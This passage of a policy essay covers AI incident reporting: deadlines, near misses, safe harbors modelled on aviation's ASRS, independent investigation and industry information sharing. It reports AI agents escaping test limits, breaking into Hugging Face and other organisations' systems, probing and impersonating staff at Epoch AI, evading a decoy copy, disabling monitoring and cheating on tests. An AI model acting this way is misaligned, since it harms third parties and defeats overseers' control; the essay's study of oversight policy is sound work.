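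Faster reporting would have saved even less time in the other known cases. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Anthropic told its victims three days, including a weekend, after finding the first three breaches. The January breach went unnoticed for about seven months, and a deadline that started in August could not have shortened that. SB 53's deadlines also apply to reports to the state, so a faster report would not necessarily have informed victims sooner.

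A deadline could have made a bigger difference if the law had required OpenAI to report agents that escaped their limits inside its own network. If the reporting period had started with the alert on 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, when the break-in was already under way.

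Even the faster report might not have prevented the breach. On-call staff would have had to recognise as reportable an event that they didn't consider serious enough to stop the test. The authority would then have needed someone who could understand the report and question OpenAI within 11 days. An internal rule could have worked faster. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

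### Did voluntary disclosure work?

There is a good case that voluntary disclosure worked. OpenAI announced its involvement a day after discovering it, and Anthropic started its own search two days later. Anthropic is the stronger example because the two victims it reached hadn't noticed the breaches, so it might have been able to keep them quiet. It published them within a week, urged other labs to search their own records, and later corrected an explanation that had been too favourable to its models. OpenAI's technical report also contains far more than SB 53 would have required.

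OpenAI had less choice about disclosing the breach. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and told law enforcement, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might well have identified OpenAI without its help. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing it quickly, but its announcement is weak evidence that a developer would disclose a breach that nobody else had noticed.

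Outsiders also learned only what someone chose to tell them. GovAI points out that the public heard about the recent incidents through independent research, AI companies, their victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. The companies decided when to publish, how much detail to give and whether to name the victims. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* notes that Anthropic didn't identify the organisations its models had entered. Outsiders therefore couldn't ask those organisations whether Anthropic's account was accurate, though the company may have had good reason to protect them.

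Voluntary disclosure therefore informed the public reasonably well about serious breaches once developers had found them, but it did much worse at showing how many other failures there were. California says that it learned of more than 80 losses of control only from OpenAI's answers to its investigators, and that it still doesn't have the full list. In November the European Commission also had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they'd had. Even if developers publish excellent reports on the breaches they choose to disclose, an authority can't judge how typical those breaches are without knowing about the rest.

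## Whether near misses should be reported

Many of the failures that authorities never hear about are near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. One that did become public happened in October 2026, when Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), the agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. They searched for hidden parts of the site, tried to insert commands into its database and impersonated Epoch staff by name. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, but they recognised it as a copy and twice returned to the real site. The agents hurt nobody, and no regulator asked for an explanation.

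The argument for reporting events like this rests on four claims:

- Near misses are far more common than harms, so there is more to learn from.
- They have the same causes as harms.
- The people involved would report them candidly.
- The recipient could use the reports.

### How common near misses are

The best-known figures come from medicine. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues (2016), in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate by Shojania and colleagues (2001) that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harms.

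Other hospital records give very different proportions. At a South African hospital, 72.5% of 200 incidents caused harm (*Nature and type of patient-reported safety incidents at a tertiary hospital*). In Estonian hospitals, about 40% of 1,973 incidents were harmless and 2% led to severe harm or death (*Planned improvement actions based on patient safety incident reports in Estonian hospitals*). In Finland, near misses made up 38% of 1,225 reports that care organisations sent one another (*Interorganisational Patient Safety Incident Reports*).

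These figures are shares of reported incidents, and people choose what to report. A patient will notice an injection that makes her ill, but probably not one that a nurse stopped in time. The South African hospital recorded 22 incidents in the first year and 110 in the third, which may reflect a change in people's willingness to report as much as a change in the hospital's safety. The studies therefore don't establish a general ratio of near misses to harms, and 300 is best treated as an upper estimate.

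Nobody has a reliable ratio of near misses to incidents for AI, but for agents, near misses are probably more common. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the American state laws, and California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Lesser misbehaviour is more common still. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. One model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead.

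Near misses are harder to count for chatbots. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the developer usually can't tell whether the user took it.

### Do near misses and harms have the same causes?

Safety researchers have argued about this for decades. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. He argued that preventing the small accidents would also prevent the large ones. Wei and Heim similarly claim that reducing near misses can also reduce harms, citing a 1999 paper by Jones and colleagues.

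Critics reply that minor and major accidents often come from different hazards. A worker's slip on a staircase may have nothing to do with what makes a refinery explode. After an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

Supporters of near-miss reporting can cite the same accident. Federal investigators found that the equipment involved had released flammable material eight times in earlier years. Those releases were near misses from the same hazard as the explosion, and fixing their cause might well have prevented it, which counting slips on the stairs could not have done.

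The claim that near misses and harms share causes is separate from Heinrich's claim about the ratio between them, and either could be true without the other. Wright and van der Schaaf made this distinction in a 2004 study of British railways, which found qualified support for common causes.

Some of the AI cases clearly share causes. Trajectory's agents, like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, were stuck on a test and looked for the answers on somebody else's systems. A report about either Trajectory's test or the OpenAI agents' earlier escapes inside the company's own network would help anyone planning a similar test, but would do little to prevent a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. The evidence therefore supports collecting reports of near misses from hazards that could cause grave harm, and gives much less reason to collect reports of all near misses.

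### Would companies report them candidly?

A near miss leaves no victim to complain or sue. This makes it cheaper for a company to admit, but also easier to hide.

Trajectory's account was candid and detailed about its own failures, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. However, Epoch published an account on the same day, and Neely thinks both organisations stayed honest because each knew the other would publish. He also accepts that both had reputational reasons to be open. When an agent breaks a limit inside its developer's own network, usually no second organisation has its own records of the incident.

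Large developers have been slow to report even actual breaches. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

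Experience in healthcare also suggests that relying on voluntary reporting alone may produce few reports and miss incidents (Dixon and Frase, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, 2024). Wei and Heim add that people fear reprisals even when a system is anonymous, and that a lack of confidentiality may skew which kinds of incident they report. An authority could then receive many reports of harmless software faults and hardly any of managers ignoring alerts.

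The argument is weakest on candour. Wei and Heim find a consensus that authorities shouldn't punish people for reporting their own near misses, but a company may still worry about its reputation, competitors and lawsuits.

### Could the recipient use the reports?

The Estonian hospitals planned improvements in response to 83% of the reported incidents, so staff paid attention to at least some events that had caused no harm. But a planned improvement may never happen. A hospital acting on its own reports also knows its wards and equipment, while an outside authority would have to understand systems it had never used.

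A regime that covers near misses might also receive a huge number of reports. England's health service encourages all staff to report events that harmed a patient or could have done so. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* notes that the service's national system had accumulated more than nine million reports since 2003. Even spread over a dozen years, that would be about 2,000 a day.

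An invented example shows what happens when a law lowers the reporting threshold. Suppose AI systems cause ten serious harms and 2,990 near misses in a year, close to the upper estimate of 300 to one. Fifty of the near misses are serious warnings, such as an agent trying to copy its own weights, and the rest are unimportant. The authority has five reviewers who each work 220 days a year, or 1,100 days in total. In the middle row, the law requires reports of a few listed kinds of near miss, which include 30 of the 50 warnings and 70 unimportant events.

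| Trigger | Reports | Serious harms and warnings | Share that are serious | Staff time per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm only | 10 | 10 | 100% | 110 days |
| Serious harm and listed near misses | 110 | 40 | 36% | 10 days |
| Serious harm and every near miss | 3,000 | 60 | 2% | About 3 hours |

Reviewers wouldn't spend the same time on each report. Under the broadest trigger, they might first spend an hour on each, which would take 375 eight-hour days and leave 725 days for investigations. Suppose they identify all ten harms, which are easy to spot, and 40 of the 50 serious warnings, but also wrongly flag 5% of the 2,940 unimportant reports, or 147. They would then have 197 cases to investigate, about a quarter of them serious, with less than four days for each. They would also have missed ten serious warnings.

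Whether this is better than the narrow trigger depends on how well the authority sorts reports. The authority finds 40 warnings it would otherwise have missed, but investigates every case less thoroughly. If reviewers wrongly flagged only 1% of the unimportant reports, they would have about 79 cases and nine days for each. Language models might help with the sorting, as they did with Hugging Face's security alerts, but the authority would have to check the reports they discarded.

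### How broad should the trigger be?

GovAI and CSET would both make near misses reportable. GovAI's September 2026 brief would also cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. A rule limited to released products would have missed most of the known agent breaches.

Dixon and Frase (2025) set out CSET's proposal in *AI Incidents*. They argue that near misses differ from incidents only in outcome and can reveal new risks early. Near misses can also show what prevented the harm. If a self-driving car runs a stop sign at an empty junction, only luck prevents a crash. If a safety driver brakes in time, the manufacturer learns that the safety driver is worth keeping. Dixon and Frase would make reporting voluntary for hazards that have not yet produced an event.

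The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for several leading developers, favors mandatory reporting for more serious incidents and generally voluntary sharing for near misses. It argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find, and that overly broad duties could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The numerical example supports the first objection. The second is also plausible, because a company that must report every near miss it finds has a reason to look less carefully.

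Arnold and Llerena, who work on AI law, reply that narrow triggers defeat the purpose of reporting. The state laws require companies to report most harmless deceptions only if they show an increased risk of catastrophe, but a company may not know whether they do until someone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report a wider range of events but keep most reports short, and save the demanding disclosures for a narrower group. That would reduce the burden on companies, though the authority would still have to read the short reports. They also suggest minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies can't avoid a duty by doing fewer of them.

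The Forum can answer that voluntary sharing already provides early warnings. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and it says the first year led to concrete safety improvements. But the pilot covers only six companies, and the Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments, so an authority could not use the pilot to find out how many agents had escaped from tests.

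GovAI and CSET have the better case that authorities need to know about some near misses, but the Forum is right that a duty to report all of them could bury the important ones. A law can address both points by specifying precisely which near misses it covers.

### What vague thresholds do

Wei and Heim describe research by Pecht and colleagues (2005) on how American carmakers took advantage of unclear requirements from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. The requirements didn't make clear which documents about safety defects manufacturers had to hand over. During investigations, manufacturers denied that defects existed, answered requests in misleading and confusing language, and denied that the problems were related to safety. In one case, the manufacturer later issued a voluntary recall for the exact problems NHTSA had identified.

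An AI developer could use the same tactics to avoid a duty to report "near misses". It could describe an agent's escape from a test as a configuration error, or say that the agent would never have done any damage. The dispute would be hard to settle because whether an event was a near miss depends on what might have happened.

Vagueness can also produce too many reports. CSET's definition covers events where something prevented harm. If a user asks a chatbot how to make a poison and a filter blocks the answer, that could count as a near miss, and a popular chatbot may block many such requests every day. A cautious company might report them all even if its competitor reports none. The AI Incident Database avoids most of this problem because its editors usually exclude cases where a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

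Leaving the definition for later is also risky. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, the United States still had no settled definition of the incidents companies would have to report under it.

Arnold and Llerena's own test would need similar work. They want companies to report the information most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks. That is a sensible aim for a legislator, but a company could easily claim that an event had taught it nothing new. They recommend letting an agency refine the rules, which could turn the aim into a usable list.

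### Lists, summaries and a voluntary channel

A law could list the near misses that matter most, using events that an engineer can recognise without guessing what might have happened. The list might include an agent that:

- reaches the internet from a test that was supposed to be offline;
- gains access to another organisation's system;
- disables or evades its monitoring;
- tries to copy a model's weights without permission.

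With such a list, OpenAI's staff would have had to report the agents' forbidden internet access weeks before the Hugging Face breach, even if they thought the test could safely continue. A brief notice would be enough at first, and staff would provide details if the authority asked for them.

The main weakness of a list is that it leaves out kinds of failure nobody has thought of. An agency could add new types as they appear and remove those it already understands well. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that some events become less important to report once people know how they happen. The list could also include a general category for unexpected events of comparable seriousness, though that would bring back some of the vagueness.

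Developers could report less serious near misses in periodic summaries. A quarterly summary might report 40 blocked attempts to leave a test environment, six successful ones and two cases of disabled monitoring, along with the number of test runs. The authority would read one document instead of 48 reports, and could ask for the records behind any surprising figure. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for many events that need no immediate response, and would let companies anonymise and aggregate them.

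Summaries would also give authorities the incident counts that the European Commission had to request from OpenAI and Anthropic. But these counts would be comparable only if every developer counted incidents the same way. Summaries are also slow. If OpenAI had reported its June alert in a summary at the end of September, authorities would have received it more than two months after the breach.

A separate voluntary channel could take everything else. A proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require reports of events such as deaths and disruption to critical infrastructure, and accept voluntary reports of near misses and operational failures. Dixon and Frase suggest that adding a voluntary option may reduce resistance to a mandatory one. Their findings from healthcare are a reason not to rely on a voluntary channel for the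 gravest near misses, although aviation has a well-known voluntary system.

The US government could build such a channel into its new reporting process. According to Hoefer, the White House task force has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for AI labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Wei and Heim suggest accepting near-miss reports from employees, users and other outsiders as well as companies. Epoch AI could have used such a channel to report the agents that probed its website, even though it didn't run them.

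## Protecting those who report, investigating, and sharing lessons

A company that honestly describes its own failure through any of these channels may be creating evidence against itself. In the invoice case, admitting that nobody reviewed the agent's permissions could prompt other developers to check their own trial accounts, but it could also help the accounting firm's lawyer in court. As Hoefer points out, the details that help prevent the next failure, such as what engineers knew at the time, could be just as useful to a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor.

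A blameless postmortem protects the engineer from her manager, but only the law can limit what courts and regulators do with her account.

### The argument for safe harbors

A safe harbor limits the penalties or liability of those who report in good faith. The argument for one is that an authority often has no other way to learn of a failure. If it fines a company for admitting one, it collects a single penalty but discourages other companies from reporting. It loses little by waiving the fine, because it would probably never have had a case without the report, and it learns what went wrong.

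Wei and Heim find that individuals and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as main reasons for not reporting. In a survey they describe, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the law protected the reports from discovery, the procedure by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Some of those physicians might not have followed through. On the AI Incident Database's website, McGregor writes that product liability for software may make it harder for companies even to collect incidents internally.

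Experts disagree about how reporting affects a company's legal risk. The policy analyst Adam Thierer told Bloomberg Government that reporting AI incidents could lead to litigation, and that a proposal that exposed companies to lawsuits would be unlikely to succeed. Jeanmarie, of the nonprofit Future Society, replied that a properly designed system reduces the risk, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. Both may be right, depending on the company. A prompt report and a quick repair would help a careful company defend itself, but the same report would hurt a company that had ignored earlier complaints.

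### Does a safe harbor protect negligence?

Suppose two earlier trial customers had complained about deleted files and the software company had done nothing. It reports the third deletion, and a very broad safe harbor bars any fine or lawsuit. The accounting firm bears the loss itself, and the company learns that reporting an incident costs less than reviewing permissions. Under such a rule, California might have been unable to sue OpenAI over any incident that OpenAI had reported first.

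Some evidence suggests that companies take more care when they must report to someone who can punish them. Wei and Heim summarise a study by Kesari (2023) of American states' laws on data breaches. Where companies had to report breaches to the state's attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the duty deterred companies from unsafe practices. In states that closed an encryption loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, but the two figures can't be added because they measure different kinds of complaint. Complaints are an indirect measure, since many victims never make one.

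Kesari's result probably applies best to AI failures that consumers notice, such as a chatbot that overcharges them. It is weaker evidence about an agent that switches off a monitor during a test, because no consumer would complain and the state would be unlikely to catch a company that did not report it.

Lawsuits don't always reveal the facts. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used broad protective orders and confidential settlements to avoid disclosing product defects. Without a safe harbor, a company may compensate the victim without telling anyone else what went wrong.

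### Narrower protection

A law can meet much of the objection by limiting what it protects. For example, it could keep the report out of court but still allow the underlying facts as evidence. The accounting firm's lawyer couldn't quote the report, but could still demand the agent's trace and question the engineers. Reporting would then neither help nor hurt the company in court.

The law could treat the internal failure log similarly, protecting the engineers' discussion of causes but leaving the raw records available. Protecting the agent's trace as well would go too far, because the firm may have no other proof of what the agent did.

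A law could also waive fines without affecting victims' claims for damages, and punish companies that abuse the protection. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, while imposing legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. A pilot would let an authority compare reports from before and after the change, and drop the protection if the reports had not improved.

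Suppose the invented law in the invoice case let the authority fine the company for the damage, but waived the fine for accidental failures that the company fully reported within 15 days and then fixed. The accounting firm could sue for its losses in all four of these cases.

| What the software company did | Is the fine waived? |
|---|---|
| Reported on day 3 and removed the delete permission for every customer | Yes |
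| Ignored two earlier complaints about deletions, then reported on day 3 | No, because it knew about the danger |
| Reported on day 3 but hid the fact that one account still had the permission | No, and it faces a second penalty for misreporting |
| Reported on day 40, after a journalist called | No, because the report was late |

The second case would be the hardest to enforce. The authority would need to see the company's record of complaints, so it would have to be able to ask for documents the company had not volunteered.

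### How aviation protects pilots

The best-known working example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs it, rather than the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026), Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, describes reporting a mistake to NASA. While flying in California, Accascina briefly flew through the corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. The controller had said to stay out, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction and Accascina heard it as permission to enter. Nobody was hurt, but the same confusion could cause a collision on another day.

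NASA's analysts read each report. According to NASA, these analysts include active and retired pilots, retired air traffic controllers and mechanics. The FAA's *AC 00-46E* explains that they delete everything that could identify the reporter or anyone else named in the report, and return the strip of the form that carries the reporter's identity. The pilot can keep the strip as proof of filing. Anyone can then search the anonymised reports in a public database, and NASA describes some of the lessons in a bulletin called CALLBACK.

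The FAA might still learn about the flight from radar and find that the pilot broke the rules. But it won't impose a civil penalty or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, a page for drone operators, lists them:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
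- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Confidentiality also has limits. If someone uses the system to report a crime or an accident, NASA forwards the report to the responsible agencies with the name attached. ASRS therefore addresses much of the objection about negligence, because it protects honest mistakes that did little damage, the violation stays on record, and a pilot who relies on the waiver after one violation can't count on it again for five years.

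NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than 2.3 million reports and now receives more than 10,000 in a typical month, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*. In 2012 the system's director said that NASA had never violated a reporter's confidentiality in its first million reports (Wood, 2012, *ASRS marks 1 million reports*). The volume of reports shows that people trust the system, but not that it has made flying safer. Research cited by Wei and Heim is better evidence of its value, because it found that ASRS had revealed information unavailable from other sources.

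The FAA also runs voluntary programmes for particular groups of workers. Under its programme for airline employees, a report can lose its protection from public disclosure if a review committee later decides that it should have been excluded from the programme (FAA, *AC 120-66C Appendix B*). The FAA is still adjusting these protections after half a century, and in October 2026 it issued an order to protect certain safety information that industry groups share voluntarily (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

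### Why the railway version struggled

The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), and also chose NASA to run it. According to figures that Wei and Heim cite from a 2022 government report, only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, just under 3%. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. The percentage counts companies of every size equally, so it doesn't show what share of railway workers could use the system.

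NASA says that the aviation and railway regulators both chose it as an independent third party because the public trusts it, and that reporters are assured of confidentiality and protection from punishment. Since the railways had the same intermediary, these features can't fully explain the success of the aviation system, ASRS. Pilots can report to ASRS without their airline's approval, but the railway system, C3RS, depended on companies agreeing to join. The FAA also involved the aviation industry in designing ASRS from early on.

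### Would the aviation model work for AI?

Several organisations have proposed borrowing from ASRS. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, has proposed a voluntary federal hub for AI incidents, inspired partly by ASRS. But AI lacks some of the conditions that make the system work for pilots.

A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace has good reason to think a controller noticed, so the waiver is worth having. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on Accascina's article, points out that no outside body can watch AI systems this way. If a developer's agent escapes and nobody else notices, the developer faces no penalty for staying silent, so it gains nothing from a waiver. A safe harbor for AI companies would therefore work better alongside audits or other checks that could reveal unreported incidents. Flores also doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after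 the summer's breaches.

The FAA's waiver protects a pilot's certificate, but AI engineers don't need a licence to work. An engineer who reports her employer's escaped agent is more likely to fear losing her job, so the law would have to protect her from her employer. The FAA runs some of its programmes for airline workers in partnership with unions, but Wei and Heim note that unions are virtually non-existent in the AI industry.

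AI incident reports would also be harder to anonymize than aviation reports. Many pilots could have strayed into the same airspace, but only a few companies could have run a hacking test on an unreleased frontier model. California keeps reports under SB 53 confidential, which avoids identifying companies but also prevents other developers from learning from the reports.

The United States would also need an agency to fill NASA's role. NIST is a plausible choice because it sets standards and doesn't regulate AI developers. But the federal guidance of October 2026 invites companies to share information with the NSA and CISA as well, so a cautious lawyer would ask who else might see a report sent to NIST.

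For these reasons, ASRS is a better model for a channel that lets individual employees report near misses than for one that relies on companies to volunteer. Like the railways, each AI company would have to decide whether joining was worth the trouble. AI companies also compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details of their models. A voluntary scheme for companies could easily have the same low take-up as C3RS unless members got something valuable in return.

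### The evidence an investigation needs

A report helps prevent further failures only if somebody finds the cause and fixes it. With AI agents, much of the evidence needed to find the cause is private and easy to delete. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), sorts the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups: system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as hidden instructions in a document; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell them apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The table applies this scheme to the invoice case, and some of the possibilities it lists are invented.

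| Group of causes | Possible cause of the deletion | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training had rewarded the agent for finishing quickly | Training documentation; access to the same version of the agent |
| Contextual | The agent could delete files, or an invoice contained hidden instructions | Permission settings; everything the agent read |
| Cognitive | The agent took "clear out" to mean "delete" | The clerk's exact words; the agent's written reasoning and actions |

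More than one of these could be true. Investigators who looked only at the agent's written reasoning might blame the misunderstanding and miss the permission. The reasoning may also be misleading, as Anthropic found when it withdrew strong claims it had based on what Claude said it believed.

Unlike plane crash investigators, people investigating an AI incident can repeat the event. They could give the same version of the agent access to a copy of the shared drive, repeat the clerk's instruction 1,000 times, and count how often the agent deleted the invoices. They could then remove the delete permission or reword the instruction, and count again. This works only if the developer has kept that version of the agent and a record of its settings.

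Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan recommend that incident reports include some of this information and that developers and deployers keep more of it for investigators who ask. GovAI wants the law to specify which data frontier developers must preserve. Any such rule would need a retention period long enough to cover incidents discovered months later. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into a real system in January, and it could not have discovered this if it had deleted its transcripts after 90 days. Keeping records longer creates privacy risks when they include customers' conversations, so a law could set a longer period for internal tests than for ordinary use.

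GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to tell whose agent took an action. When Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI announced its involvement five days later. With reliable attribution, Hugging Face might have been able to contact OpenAI immediately.

### Checking the repair

The federal guidance asks developers to investigate and strengthen controls before restarting an agent, but it is voluntary. GovAI proposes requiring developers to plan how to fix a failure, and having someone check that they made the changes.

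The follow-up matters because a sensible plan can still fail in practice. In the invoice case, the first fix missed one of the 12 trial accounts. An authority that had asked only for the plan would have closed the case with one customer still at risk. It could instead ask for the test results, which would take the company little extra work.

### Should the developer investigate itself?

The developer usually has to start the investigation because it has the records and needs to stop the damage. Its engineers also know the system far better than outsiders do. But the developer may not want to find that its managers ignored a warning or that the product should never have been launched, and it can end the investigation once it has found a technical fault.

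It helps when a company invites outsiders to investigate, as OpenAI did when METR and Redwood Research examined its models' behaviour. But the company can choose the investigators and limit what they see. GovAI concludes that the limited, voluntary investigations into incidents such as the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. It proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU's rules don't require these.

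The usual model for an independent investigator is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but has no regulatory power. Wei and Heim attribute its collaborative process to this lack of power, its insulation from politics and its willingness to involve outside experts and interested parties. Companies take part partly because they get access to information about the accident.

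The NTSB also keeps learning from accidents separate from assigning liability. By law, parties to a civil lawsuit for damages may use the investigators' factual findings as evidence, but not the board's report on the accident. Victims' families can therefore prove what happened, but they have to argue separately about who was at fault.

The board's weakness is that it can't order anyone to follow its advice. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. By September 2026 the NTSB had judged the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had not, for example, agreed to require ADS-B In, a system that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. But the board's independence allowed it to criticise the regulator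 in public. An agency that both regulated AI and investigated its failures would have less reason to look for faults in its own rules.

CSET recommends creating an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations based on the evidence. The agency would face problems that the NTSB mostly doesn't. A plane crash is hard to hide, but the agency would often have to rely on the developer to report an AI incident. It would also need legal power to obtain the developer's records, and staff who understood frontier models and didn't work for the companies that make them.

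An AI investigation agency could take a few serious cases each year and leave developers to investigate most failures themselves. It would check a sample of their investigations, which would give developers a reason to do the routine ones properly. The agency then wouldn't have to cover everything from hospital software to trading bots in depth.

### How lessons reach other developers

Other developers need to hear about the cause of a failure because, as Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) notes, a flaw in one general-purpose AI system is often present in similar systems. The paper proposes a central body that would receive standardised reports and forward them to every affected company. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a prototype called FLARE-AI, an open-source system through which anyone can report a flaw or incident (*AI Needs a Better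 Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). At launch, it could deliver reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

Among the largest developers, the main arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025. All the Forum's member companies signed it, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricted sharing to them. The six current members can share three kinds of information:

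- Vulnerabilities: weaknesses in models, such as prompts that get around their safeguards.
- Threats: attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them, including who might be responsible.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or acting autonomously.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use shared information only for safety and security, such as testing a model for a reported weakness or preparing a response plan. The Forum says it also had to design the scheme to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, since the members are competitors.

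The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology or cybersecurity requests that could have both harmless and dangerous uses. The update says this sharing supported members' efforts to make their models safer, but doesn't say how many items they shared or which failures the sharing prevented. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says that, as of November 2025, the details of how companies implemented and used the agreement were unclear.

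The breaches of 2026 tested the agreement, and the public record isn't encouraging. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all signed it before their models broke into real organisations' systems. OpenAI staff knew by late June that agents had escaped their limits during a hacking test, which seems to fit the agreement's category for autonomous capabilities. Yet Anthropic didn't search its own tests until after OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July. If OpenAI privately shared an earlier warning, that warning didn't prompt Anthropic's search.

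The agreement also leaves out many companies that could benefit. xAI and the Chinese developers aren't members, and neither are the thousands of companies that build products on other companies' models. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule, under which only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from others. This would discourage free-riding, but it would also exclude small companies that have nothing to contribute and may need the warnings most.

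In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a broader scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance has more than 100 members, but it launched without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to Cawley's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as an example and describes confidential reports of incidents and near misses, joint analysis, and published guidance. Members would have to meet deadlines, such as notifying customers within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The scheme wouldn't replace existing legal duties to report.

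SAFE would accept a wider range of lessons than the Forum's agreement, including failures of monitoring and human operations. It would cover OpenAI's main mistake before the Hugging Face breach, which was that staff who handled one alert didn't know about earlier ones. But the alliance published SAFE as a draft, and without the leading developers it would miss many of the most serious incidents.

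Accascina's main criticism is that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. SAFE's member organisations would run it, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers", a role that Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) also describes. Accascina would keep individual reports confidential but make the lessons public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company whose system failed could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it wouldn't have the final say on publication.

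That is a sensible rule for most AI failures. Details that would help attackers, such as the wording of hidden text in an invoice, could be withheld until developers had fixed the weakness, with a release date set in advance.
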